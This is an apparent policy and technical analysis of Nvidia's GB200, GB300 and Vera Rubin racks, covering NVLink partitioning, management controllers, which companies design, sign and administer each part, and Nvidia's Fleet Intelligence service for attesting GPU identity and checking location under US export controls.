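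Within its group, each GPU still has its full NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Data for a GPU in another group has to leave the tray through a network card. The DGX GB200 has one card per GPU, which runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. The cards in the GB300 are twice as fast.

| Path from one GPU to another | Peak speed in each direction | Time to move 90 gigabytes |
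|---|---|---|
| NVLink, within a group | 900 GB/s | 0.1 seconds |
| Network card, between groups (GB300) | 100 GB/s | 0.9 seconds |
| Network card, between groups (GB200) | 50 GB/s | 1.8 seconds |

At theoretical peak speeds, communication between groups has one-ninth of the bandwidth of communication within a group in a GB300 rack and one-eighteenth in a GB200 rack. Real transfers are slower.

How much the split matters depends on how often the GPUs need to exchange data. It would not affect a job on one GPU, or on eight GPUs in the same group. Nvidia's reference design lists 720 gigabytes of GPU memory per GB300 tray, so a two-tray group would have about 1.4 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in that with some memory left over, and the operator could run nine copies at once, one per group.

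The split would be worst for jobs that spread one model over dozens of GPUs and exchange intermediate results at every step. Engineers could rearrange such a job to keep most of the traffic within a group, but that takes work and is not always efficient. They faced a similar limit on the HGX H100, where, according to Nvidia's guidance on scheduling jobs, a group of GPUs linked entirely by NVLink could be no larger than one server, which usually has eight. Companies still trained many of the leading models of 2024 on H100 servers, and a split GB200 rack would have faster GPUs.

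Splitting the fabric would therefore make large-scale training more expensive without preventing it. Very large training runs already use many racks, and the traffic between racks goes through the same network cards. Stopping groups of GPUs from training a model together would require restricting those cards as well.

The split could still be useful as a graduated penalty. For example, an operator whose licence had lapsed could keep serving existing customers from small groups of GPUs, but would lose the rack's main advantage over ordinary servers. Switching off the power would cut off those customers too.

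### Is a rack easier to govern than loose servers?

An inspector can find and count GPUs more easily in NVL72 racks than in eight-GPU servers. A full rack weighs well over a tonne, so it is hard to remove unnoticed. A small team with a lift can move an eight-GPU server, and an operator can spread nine of them, which together hold as many GPUs as one rack, across several buildings.

A rack's demand for electricity is also harder to hide. The DGX GB200 draws 120 kilowatts in a single cabinet. Nine eight-GPU servers might need a broadly similar amount, but they can be spread across ordinary racks in different rooms. A site with NVL72 racks also needs pipes for liquid cooling, which the GPUs and CPUs require, while fans cool the other components. Many eight-GPU servers need only cold air. An inspector could therefore rule out many buildings without going inside.

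These advantages shrink if someone takes the rack apart. Compute trays slide out for repair. Whoever removed one would have to supply 50-volt power and liquid cooling, and would lose the NVLink connection to other trays, but would still have four powerful GPUs. Fabric Manager's records should show that the tray is missing, which gives inspectors a reason to compare the GPUs in each rack with an earlier list instead of just counting racks.

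Sending commands to a rack is more complicated than sending them to separate servers. Nine HGX servers have nine host BMCs and nine HMCs. A DGX GB200 rack with the same number of GPUs has 18 of each, plus nine switch BMCs and eight power shelf controllers, for a total of 53 controllers. Each has firmware that can be out of date or contain a flaw. The rack's common management network offsets some of this complexity because one piece of software can command all the controllers, but large operators use similar tools for separate servers.

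The rack's main advantage for control is that its parts depend on one another. A modified eight-GPU server can work alone, whatever firmware its neighbours run, but a compute tray in an NVL72 is worth its price only if it can use the rack's switches, which need Nvidia's fabric software. A limit in that software would apply to all 72 GPUs, even if the operator tampered with some of the trays.

That applies only to what the fabric can restrict. The operator could give up NVLink and use the trays separately, so restricting whether the GPUs can run at all would still require controls on the GPUs themselves or on their power.

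### What changes with Vera Rubin

The Vera Rubin NVL72 seems to keep two controllers per tray. *Add NVIDIA VR-NVL BMC* (Huang, 2026), submitted to the Linux kernel in July 2026, describes the new tray's host BMC so that Linux can run on it. The file carries Nvidia's copyright and lists the wires that connect the BMC to the rest of the tray.

Several of those wires go to a separate HMC, which has its own ERoT. The host BMC can reset the HMC, put it into recovery mode and control its standby power. If the final hardware matches the file, whoever controls the host BMC's firmware could keep the HMC switched off. That would be a serious weakness for any governance function that ran only on the HMC, unless the GPUs stopped working without the HMC.

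Other wires let the host BMC force a shutdown of either of the tray's two processor boards, or apply a "power brake", a signal that normally makes hardware cut its power use quickly. These signals could restrict a tray faster and more directly than a command to its operating system. But the file describes only the wiring, and the firmware will determine which of these functions an administrator can use and whether any of them requires Nvidia's approval.

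Partitions should carry over too. Nvidia plans to support the same fabric-aware management software on Vera Rubin, including the eight-GPU Rubin NVL8.

A larger change is confidential computing, which encrypts and isolates a customer's data while the processors work on it, so even the operator cannot read it. Nvidia advertises this protection for the whole Vera Rubin rack, including the CPUs, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. A company could then run a valuable model on someone else's rack with less fear of theft.

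Confidential computing would make it harder for an operator to examine what a customer was computing, even if a regulator required the operator to do so. But it relies on attestation, so customers would have a commercial reason to demand signed proof of what firmware the rack is running, and a regulator could ask for the same proof. Encryption would not protect a job from the restrictions described above, because an operator can turn off the power without being able to read the customer's data.

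## Which tasks have passed from server makers to Nvidia

The Vera Rubin NVL72 also leaves server makers with less of the compute tray to design. In late 2025, analysts reported that Nvidia would supply the trays fully assembled. That would give Nvidia more of the engineering and revenue, but not necessarily more control over running machines, because a company can design every part of a server without holding its administrator password.

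### How the industry numbers the stages of assembly

Manufacturers number the stages of building a server, and a higher number means a more complete product. Level 6 (L6) is a circuit board with its chips in place. L10 is a complete, tested server or compute tray, and L11 is a rack with its trays installed.

People apply the numbers loosely. According to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*, the main board of the GB200 is at L7 to L8. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, count the making of the same board as L6. They also describe which companies do the physical work at each stage:

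| Level | Product | GB200 and GB300 racks | Vera Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L6 | Board with its chips | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn |
| L10 | Compute tray | Many server makers | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron on automated lines; some others without automation |
| L11 | Complete rack | Server makers | Server makers |

The same kinds of company do most of this work from one generation to the next. The main change is at L10, where the three companies with automated lines can also make trays for smaller server makers. Inspectors who wanted to record every tray's identity before it left the factory could therefore start with those three.

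### From the HGX board to the Vera Rubin tray

In an HGX server, Nvidia designs only the GPU board and leaves the rest, including most of the cooling, to the server maker. This is still the case in the newest generation. StorageNewsletter (2026) reported that at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, the manufacturer Compal showed its own high-density GPU systems and liquid cooling, which it promoted for use with the HGX Rubin NVL8. Supermicro (2026) advertises its in-house design and manufacturing for both that board and the Vera Rubin rack.

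With the GB200, Nvidia took over the CPU motherboard. Its Bianca board carries two GPUs and a Grace CPU, and each compute tray holds two of these boards. According to Chu and colleagues, many server makers bought the boards from Nvidia and built their own trays around them. The server makers still had a good deal of engineering to do, including the cooling and the wiring between the boards and the front of the tray. The wiring caused a lot of trouble because workers could easily damage the fast network cables in the crowded chassis, and one tray took about two hours to assemble.

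Nvidia removed the internal cables from the Vera Rubin tray. The tray consists of ten modules of six types:

- Two boards, each with two GPUs and one Vera CPU.
- Four modules for network adapters and storage.
- One module each for power delivery, system management and BlueField-4, Nvidia's latest network processor.
- A midplane, which is an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray that the other modules plug into.

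Nvidia says assembly now takes five minutes. Factories used to fit the cold plates, which carry heat away from the chips, while assembling the tray. They now attach the plates to each module beforehand, so the tray's assembler mostly slots finished parts together.

Nvidia also buys the main memory for the Vera CPUs, whereas in an HGX server the server maker buys the main memory. Chu and colleagues think Nvidia's size gets it better prices, which would shelter its customers from some of the recent rise in memory costs. So server makers have lost purchasing work as well as design work, partly because Nvidia can buy memory more cheaply.

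### The reports about L10 trays

In November 2025 the bank J.P. Morgan reported that Nvidia planned to ship complete L10 trays to its partners, starting with Vera Rubin. Each tray would arrive with its processors, memory, network adapters, power components and liquid cooling installed and tested. J.P. Morgan gave the GPUs' rising power draw as one motive. A Blackwell Ultra GPU draws up to 1.4 kilowatts and a Rubin GPU up to 1.8 or 2.3, which makes the cooling harder to design. Tom's Hardware called the information unofficial and estimated that the trays "probably" account for 90% of a server's cost.

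That percentage includes parts Nvidia already supplied, so it overstates how much of the server has passed to Nvidia. The GPUs are the most expensive parts of a tray, and Nvidia has always supplied them. In the GB200 it already sold them on a finished board with the CPU. Only the cooling, the remaining circuit boards and the assembly would be new, and they are probably a much smaller share of the cost. The 90% is also a share of cost, and a cheap management chip can matter more to an enforcement point than an expensive heat sink.

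A J.P. Morgan analyst raised the plan on an earnings call with Wistron, one of the companies that would make the trays. Wistron replied that "the work is still done by Wistron", whoever the end customer was, and that it expected little effect on its business (Zuhair, *NVIDIA Reportedly Planning a Major Shift in Its AI Business Model*). Nvidia had not then confirmed the change.

Wistron's answer is compatible with J.P. Morgan's account, because a factory can use the same workers and machines to make the same tray for Nvidia that it would otherwise have made for a cloud company or a server brand. Nvidia would place the order, approve the parts and sell the tray. Server makers that competed by designing better trays, rather than the factories, have the most to lose.

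Nvidia might also take over from cloud companies and their chosen server makers in buying the chassis, cables and cooling parts and bargaining with the suppliers, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025). TrendForce also cited a warning from the Taiwanese newspaper *Economic Daily News* that cloud companies wanting to customise their servers might switch to their own chips. That option limits what Nvidia can demand of its largest customers.

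The plan was still unconfirmed in 2026. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, said that Nvidia "reportedly" intended to supply the L10 trays. It also suggested, as speculation, that Nvidia might eventually take over the assembly of whole racks.

### What Nvidia and its partners shipped in autumn 2026

Nvidia confirmed in November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped. The product brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces Nvidia's announcement, lists Vera Rubin systems as generally available from Oracle and Google Cloud.

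By December, shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, gave the figure at a conference in Washington, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). The racks went to both large cloud companies and neoclouds.

Server makers still sell these racks under their own names. *Computex 2026* (Brown, 2026) names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among more than two dozen companies building Vera Rubin systems, though some specialise in storage or software. ASUS planned to ship more of its own-brand NVL72 racks in the last quarter of 2026 but gave no volumes, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

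These figures don't show who ordered the trays from the factory. An ASUS rack might contain trays that ASUS assembled, bought from Foxconn or bought complete from Nvidia. The public evidence supports the claim that Nvidia designs almost all of the tray and that a few factories make it at scale. J.P. Morgan's broader claim that Nvidia also sells every finished tray still rests on an analyst's report.

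Nvidia is also standardising products larger than a rack. At the Washington conference it announced a plan with Foxconn to deliver seven Vera Rubin racks in one container, with the cooling already connected. Nvidia expects this to cut installation on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. Foxconn would build these containers too.

### Designing, signing, distributing and administering

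Nvidia's growing share of the hardware matters for governance only if it gives Nvidia some control over how the hardware behaves. Four kinds of control are easy to confuse: designing the hardware, signing its firmware, distributing updates and administering the running machine. The power limit of a Rubin GPU involves all four.

Before any sale, Nvidia designed the GPU to draw up to 2,300 watts, which set the requirements for the wiring and cooling. The design also determines which components exist. If a tray has no wire between a controller and the power supply, a later software update cannot make that controller switch the power off.

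Nvidia also signs the GPU's firmware, so it could in principle release a version with a lower maximum. That version would have no effect until it reached the machine. For servers sold under other brands, the server maker often delivers firmware updates, and it can delay a release or not provide one for an old model.

The operator administers the machine, including installing updates and choosing settings. Nvidia offers two default power profiles for the Rubin GPU, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, but operators can pick any limit up to the maximum. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI laboratories have run their GPUs at lower power to save electricity.

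A company can hold any one of these powers without the others. For example, Wistron makes boards it did not design, Dell distributes GPU firmware it cannot sign, and Nvidia signs firmware for hundreds of thousands of machines it cannot log in to.

### What server makers and cloud companies have kept

Server makers have kept the host BMC, even in J.P. Morgan's account. Tom's Hardware reports that partners receiving complete trays would still add their own management controller and software. AMI lists the GB200, GB300 and HGX B300 among the platforms its Nvidia add-on supports, so an independent supplier can provide host BMC software for Nvidia's racks as well as for ordinary servers.

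Large cloud companies have kept more of these tasks. In the GB300, they redesigned much of the front half of the compute tray. Most replaced Nvidia's BlueField-3 with their own network processor, and they also chose different storage, power and management modules. Chu and colleagues say the resulting designs vary significantly between companies.

The Vera Rubin tray leaves server makers less to design. Nvidia lets customers replace only three of the tray's modules: power delivery, BlueField-4 and system management. Each replacement has to fit the space and connectors Nvidia specifies, so cloud companies have been redesigning their own network processors to match BlueField-4's dimensions. Amazon, for example, has a version of the rack that uses its own Nitro network hardware.

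The management module may be the most important of the three for governance, although it is one of the smaller parts of the tray. It includes the tray's secure control module, a standard type of card that normally carries the host BMC. This card seems to be wired so that it can keep Nvidia's HMC switched off. A cloud company that kept this wiring in its own module could do the same. Nvidia might then depend on the customer's controller to reach the HMC, even if it had designed nine-tenths of the tray by cost.

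BlueField-4 has a built-in management controller and can run all eight of the tray's other network adapters, which would make it a good place to observe or restrict traffic between trays. In an announcement that TechPowerUp reproduces, Nvidia says BlueField-4 runs a program called Sentry, which independently monitors AI agents and enforces security policies on them. The operator would choose those policies, but a regulator might one day want to supply some of its own.

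In February 2026 Chu and colleagues expected only a handful of customers, mainly CoreWeave and smaller neoclouds, to use BlueField-4 in their compute trays. They thought most large cloud companies would find it too expensive and install their own processor or a plain network adapter instead. Nvidia announced in November that Meta planned to deploy more BlueField chips, so the forecast may have been too low. But BlueField-4 also works in storage systems, so Meta's chips may not go into its compute trays. A governance function in BlueField-4 would probably cover many small operators but miss some of the largest ones.

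### Open designs and closed keys

Nvidia has openly shared much of the design that it took over from server makers. In October 2026, a year after announcing the plan, it contributed the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray to the Open Compute Project, according to *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026) and other trade reports. The contribution came with MGX 1.2, a new version of Nvidia's standards for building servers and racks. This version covers racks of up to 250 kilowatts and specifies components such as the liquid-cooling connections and the metal bar that distributes power.

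Any server maker can develop products from these blueprints, and more than 80 companies now supply parts or systems for the latest MGX racks. This is evidence against the idea that Nvidia is shutting server makers out. But these companies all build to Nvidia's dimensions. According to 张's Chinese report on the announcement, *英伟达开放Vera Rubin机架设计，AI数据中心标准之争提前打响*, some analysts see the contribution as an attempt to make Nvidia's specifications the industry standard. Both readings can be right, because open blueprints let more companies manufacture the hardware while concentrating its design at Nvidia.

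Nvidia also released four pieces of open-source software, listed in *英伟达开放 Vera Rubin 机架设计* (杨, 2026). They configure switches, stress-test groups of GPUs, manage a rack's firmware and set up new servers. The firmware manager could slightly reduce operators' dependence on Nvidia, since they can read the code that installs updates and change when or how it runs. But the updates still need Nvidia's signature.

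A server maker or cloud company can build host BMC software from the public code Nvidia contributes to OpenBMC, adapt it and install it on a controller it owns, but cannot use it to replace a GPU's firmware.

### Who holds each power now

The table shows which companies might hold each of the four powers. Some entries are inferences. For example, cloud companies rarely publish who signs the firmware on their custom modules, and Nvidia has published less about managing the Vera Rubin rack than about managing the GB300.

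| Power | System | Nvidia | Server makers | Large cloud companies | Smaller operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the hardware | HGX server | GPU board | Most of the rest | Can order custom servers | Choose a product |
| | GB300 rack | Main boards, switches and rack | Tray around the main boards | Own network, storage, power and management parts | Choose a product |
| | Vera Rubin rack | Almost the whole tray and rack | Management module and rack-level details | Up to three modules, in Nvidia's dimensions | Choose a product |
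| Signing firmware | HGX server | GPU board | Usually the host BMC and BIOS | Own controllers | None |
| | GB300 rack | GPUs, CPUs, HMC and NVLink switches | Host BMC in many of their own models | Own controllers | None |
| | Vera Rubin rack | Probably the same as the GB300 | Probably the same as the GB300 | Own controllers | None |
| Distributing updates | HGX server | Issues releases for the GPU board | Package them for customers | Can run their own rollout | Depend on server maker or Nvidia |
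| | GB300 rack | Issues coordinated releases for most of the rack | Package them and add their own firmware | Can run their own rollout | Depend on server maker or Nvidia |
| | Vera Rubin rack | Probably the same, with an open-source firmware manager | Probably the same | Can run their own rollout | Depend on server maker or Nvidia |
| Administering the machine | All three | Only machines it operates itself | Only if the operator gives them access | Yes | Yes |

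Hardware design has shifted to Nvidia more than any other task. Nvidia took over part of this work when it combined the CPU and GPUs on one board for the GB200, and more when it divided the Vera Rubin tray into standard modules. This affects every NVL72 buyer, but a small neocloud gets Nvidia's design almost unaltered, while a large cloud company can still replace the modules that connect the tray to its network and management systems. Buyers of HGX servers have seen much less change, apart from the network adapters that Nvidia added to the B300 board.

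Nvidia's power to sign firmware has also grown. Server makers never had that power over Nvidia's GPUs, but in a GB200 or GB300 rack Nvidia also supplies the firmware for the CPUs and switch trays. This growth came with Nvidia's CPU and the rack-wide NVLink fabric, a generation before the reported L10 trays, so it doesn't depend on whether J.P. Morgan is right about who sells the trays.

Control over updates has passed only partly to Nvidia. It now coordinates the firmware versions for most of a rack, so server makers have less freedom to choose their own combinations. But Dell, Lenovo and others still support the machines they sell, and a large cloud company can test a release for as long as it likes before installing it. A smaller operator is also free to refuse a release, but without its own firmware engineers it will more often install whatever its supplier recommends.

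Administration has not passed to Nvidia. Operators of all sizes hold the passwords for their HGX servers and GB300 racks, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia has reserved a login for itself on Vera Rubin. An L10 tray would arrive like any other server, and the operator would then set the passwords. Nvidia could access the tray remotely only if the operator let it in or installed software that reported back to Nvidia.

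## How Nvidia verifies the identity and location of deployed GPUs

Operators can already install Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that reports back to Nvidia. It sends readings from the GPUs and, for newer models, cryptographic proof that they are genuine. Nvidia first presented the service as an aid to maintenance, but in November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to use it so that US export officials could check which GPUs the neoclouds had and where.

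### From installation to a verdict

An operator has to apply to join, and Nvidia reviews the application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. Nvidia's *Usage* page and its general-release announcement together describe how the service then checks a GPU:

1. The operator installs the service's program, called the agent, which requires full administrator rights over the operating system.
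2. The operator enrols the server with a secret code from Nvidia's website. The agent exchanges the code for credentials that let it send data to Nvidia.
3. The agent obtains a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and asks the GPU for evidence about its firmware.
4. The GPU returns signed measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
5. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service checks the signature and the nonce. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the VBIOS.
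6. The attestation service returns a pass or fail, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard.

The nonce stops an operator from recording a valid response and replaying it after the GPU is no longer there. By default the agent repeats the check every 24 hours, and the operator can shorten the interval to five minutes. Nvidia also checks whether it has revoked the certificate that authenticates the GPU's key.

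A smuggled B300 would pass attestation as easily as a legal one, so the result is useful only alongside a list of the GPUs an operator should have. Suppose a neocloud buys 1,000 B300s and secretly resells 100 of them. It cannot fake the missing 100, because it has no valid keys for them. An auditor with the sales records would find that only 900 GPUs pass and could ask to see the other 100.

The operator can also produce an inventory report for an auditor. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, it includes serial numbers, firmware versions, the server's internet address, city and coordinates, and the detailed attestation result. The attestation verdict can be "Verified", "Unverified", "Degraded", "Pending", "Unsupported" or "Unknown", so an auditor needs a rule for verdicts that are neither a clear pass nor a clear fail.

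Nvidia can sign this report, which lets a regulator detect later edits but does not make the contents more reliable. Only the attestation results depend on the GPU's key. The agent gathers much of the other information on a computer that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could feed it false data. Errors can also be accidental. An early version of the service showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs.

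### Does the service use the HMC?

The identity check does not appear to use the HMC. Nvidia's *Architecture* page traces the agent's data from the GPU through its driver and two layers of Nvidia monitoring software, with no management controller in the path. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, also collects evidence from Nvidia GPUs through the driver on the server, so the GPU can prove its identity without the controller on its baseboard.

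Nvidia has since added a second way to collect data. The release notes for version 1.8 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention an "out-of-band collector" that reads the health of firmware components on HGX boards. Version 1.9 distinguishes servers with one type of agent from those with both. On an HGX server, the HMC normally supplies this kind of information through the host BMC, so the collector probably reads the HMC's data. The notes do not name the HMC, and they mention the collector only in connection with maintenance, not attestation or location.

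An out-of-band collector could keep reporting after someone switched off or erased the operating system. That would help an inspector distinguish a crashed server from a missing one. But the operator also administers the host BMC, so the collector's reports would not be independent evidence.

Nvidia can verify a GPU's identity without controlling the board or rack around it. Fleet Intelligence also monitors GPUs on PCIe cards, which have no HGX baseboard. The server maker has little control over this monitoring, because the Fleet Intelligence agent runs on an operating system that the operator chooses and manages. Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia information about deployed hardware that it did not previously have, but it depends on the operator's cooperation rather than on the HGX design.

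The agent only reads information. According to Nvidia, it does not change the server's configuration, and operators can inspect its source code or save a sample of its output to see what it collects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could not use the agent to switch off GPUs it found in China, though the data might help the company work out how they got there.

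Operators, by contrast, can easily switch off the agent. One command stops it, another deletes its credentials, and a configuration setting turns off attestation while other monitoring continues. The dashboard would show that the server had stopped reporting, but not why. Operators can have the service remove servers that stay offline too long, but inventory reports still list those servers with their removal dates. An auditor can use those dates to decide which servers to ask about.

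### Which GPUs can prove their identity

Fleet Intelligence can monitor more GPU generations than it can attest. Nvidia's general-release announcement listed Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin as supported. Version 1.4 added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace, but attestation still works only on Blackwell and later generations.

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
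|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300, GB200, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Yes |

Without a signed response from the GPU, an auditor reading an inventory report that lists an H100 has to trust the software agent that produced it and the operating system beneath that agent. An operator with administrator rights could probably use the agent's public source code to write a version that reports H100s the operator no longer has. This matters because the US has restricted exports of the A100 and H100 since 2022.

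Hopper GPUs can sign attestation evidence, an ability Nvidia introduced for confidential computing, so the lack of Hopper attestation in Fleet Intelligence seems to be a limit of the service and not of the chip. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, Fleet Intelligence attests only systems that are not in confidential-computing mode, which may explain why it does not attest Hopper GPUs. In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the company was examining options for older generations.

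Because of the same restriction, Fleet Intelligence would not attest the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia's newest hardware, if a neocloud ran it in confidential-computing mode. The neocloud's customers could demand attestation through other tools, but Nvidia or a regulator would need another way to get the proof.

### How delay limits distance

A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply shows that whoever sent it is nearby. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a question and receives the answer *t* milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 200*t* kilometres there and back. The responder can be no further away than half of that:

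distance ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

Suppose that a neocloud says its GPUs are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a verifier has a server in Singapore. The island of Hainan, off China's southern coast, is about 2,000 kilometres away, and Shenzhen is about 2,600. Three possible measurements would support quite different conclusions:

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | What the verifier can conclude |
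|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 400 km | The responder is in or near Singapore and cannot be in China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The responder could be in several countries, but not in China |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | The responder could be in Johor, Shenzhen or Shanghai |

A fast reply is strong evidence that the GPUs are near the server timing it, because an operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A slow reply is weak evidence of location. For example, a 40-millisecond reply could come from GPUs in China, or the neocloud could have a slow connection. A verifier should therefore repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time.

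The formula uses the speed of a signal in fibre. Radio signals and lasers in open air travel about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would use 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. The 4- and 10-millisecond replies would still rule out China.

Real networks add delay because cables follow coasts, roads and railways instead of straight lines, and routers hold data briefly before passing it on. The GPU also needs time to compute its answer. If it took five milliseconds to produce a signature, and the verifier could not be sure of that figure, this delay alone would add 500 kilometres to the possible distance.

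Location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there can rule out a GPU being across the border only if its reply arrives within about 1.5 milliseconds. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the GPU must be within range of all of them, but each measurement still contains some unexplained delay.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, says this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). The theoretical round trip at that distance is 0.8 milliseconds. A verifier using a single server could reach that precision only if the server were close to the data centre, the cable were fairly direct and the GPU's response time were known very precisely. The figure may be realistic in a region with many servers but seems optimistic as a worldwide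 standard.

In a December 2025 article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location verification based on the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said its precision would be comparable to that of other internet-based services.

It is unclear whether the released service works this way. Its inventory reports contain a city, a country and coordinates, but no measured delay. Nvidia could instead be looking up the server's internet address in a database, which would be easier to fool. The agent can send its data through a proxy, an intermediate computer that may be in another country, and the lookup would then return the proxy's location. Reports also include a "compute zone", but according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, this is a label the operator gives the agent.

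### Why the GPU itself has to answer

Measuring the delay to a computer shows where that computer is, but not necessarily where the GPU is. In the Johor example, the neocloud could send its GPUs to Shenzhen and leave a cheap PC in Johor to answer the verifier. The PC would reply within a few milliseconds, and the verifier would correctly locate the PC in Johor.

The verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh nonce and accepting only an answer signed with the GPU's own key. The PC in Johor has no copy of the key, so it would have to forward the nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. The neocloud can't prepare the signature in advance because it doesn't know the nonce.

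The verifier has to time the GPU's signed answer. If it timed an ordinary network message and requested attestation separately, the PC could answer the timed message itself and forward the attestation request to Shenzhen, and the neocloud would pass both tests. Fleet Intelligence already uses nonces and GPU signatures, but Nvidia's description of its attestation sequence does not include timing the GPU's answer.

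Better timing may not require new chips. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia H100s. This is evidence that the method can work on existing hardware, but a demonstration does not show how well it would resist an operator trying to cheat.

### From an optional service to a requirement

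Nvidia described the service publicly in December 2025, soon after the Reuters report. It called the service "opt-in" and "customer-installed" and said its GPUs had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The announcement did not mention smuggling. An optional tool could help an honest company keep track of its GPUs, but a smuggler had no reason to install it.

The neoclouds Lambda and IREN were among the companies that tested early versions. Nvidia (2026) published version 1.2.1 of the agent under an open-source licence in April and made the service generally available in May. It still promoted the service mainly for finding faults and making better use of expensive hardware. Version 1.5 added signed inventory reports, which made the service better suited to outside audits.

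On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it "will require" neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, as part of a larger programme against smuggling. It described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Nvidia was shipping in Vera Rubin racks every two months.

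The announcement came as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was expected to testify to Congress about China's access to the company's GPUs. BIS had also just issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The agent cannot prevent operators from turning it off, so enforcement would have to come from contracts or from Nvidia's control over future sales. A growing neocloud that needs new GPUs every year would have a strong reason to comply, but a front company that had already received all the GPUs it wanted would have much less to lose by refusing.

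The requirement also covers only one kind of buyer. US neoclouds are exempt, and Nvidia did not mention universities or ordinary companies, although C4ADS has traced restricted chips to China through university purchases. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites to check that its products are still there. Those visits may remain the better way to check Hopper GPUs, which Fleet Intelligence cannot attest.

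Little is publicly known about how Nvidia's channel partners, which resell and integrate its products, view the requirement. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin on the day of the announcement. Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American channel partner with a regional hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks, and that they risked "vilifying an entire region".

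Those objections were mainly to the government's licensing rules. Rudometkin said the company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A reseller with honest customers could benefit from a tool that distinguished those customers from smugglers. Neoclouds that would have to share data with Nvidia might see it differently, so one reseller's view is not evidence of theirs.

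### CSET's case for independent checks

Remote checks appeal to governments partly because BIS has few staff and resources to track chips through complicated supply chains, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In its September 2026 report, CSET compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favoured a central system based on signal delay, supplemented by physical inspections.

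CSET judged this combination more robust than inventory management tools, video inspections, asking operators to mail in chips for examination, or other ways of finding a device's location. It expected measuring delay to cost less than physical inspections alone and to scale better to large numbers of chips, though it still called the cost "non-trivial".

This is not an endorsement of Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia has documented it, the service resembles an inventory tool with a strong identity check, and its method of finding a location is unclear. The arrangement also differs from CSET's proposal in who would be responsible for what:

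| Question | CSET's proposal | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system find a chip? | Signal delay to dedicated servers | Unclear in the released version |
| Who runs the servers? | A third party certified by BIS | Nvidia |
| Who must report a chip in the wrong place? | One central body, even after resale | Operators produce reports for audits |
| Who follows up? | Physical inspectors | BIS audits and Nvidia's site visits |

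Resale is the hardest case for Nvidia's arrangement. If a neocloud sells a server to another company, the first owner can remove it from the service, and the new owner might not be a neocloud or might never enrol it. CSET wants a single body to know where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, a trusted third party or the chip designers, including Nvidia.

CSET recommends an independent operator for the servers because Nvidia would have a conflict of interest. Nvidia sells GPUs to the companies that Fleet Intelligence would help to audit. If Nvidia found that a large customer had diverted GPUs, reporting the customer could cost Nvidia sales and bring scrutiny of its own compliance. Nvidia may well report such cases anyway, but a regulator that relied only on Nvidia's servers would find it hard to tell whether it had.

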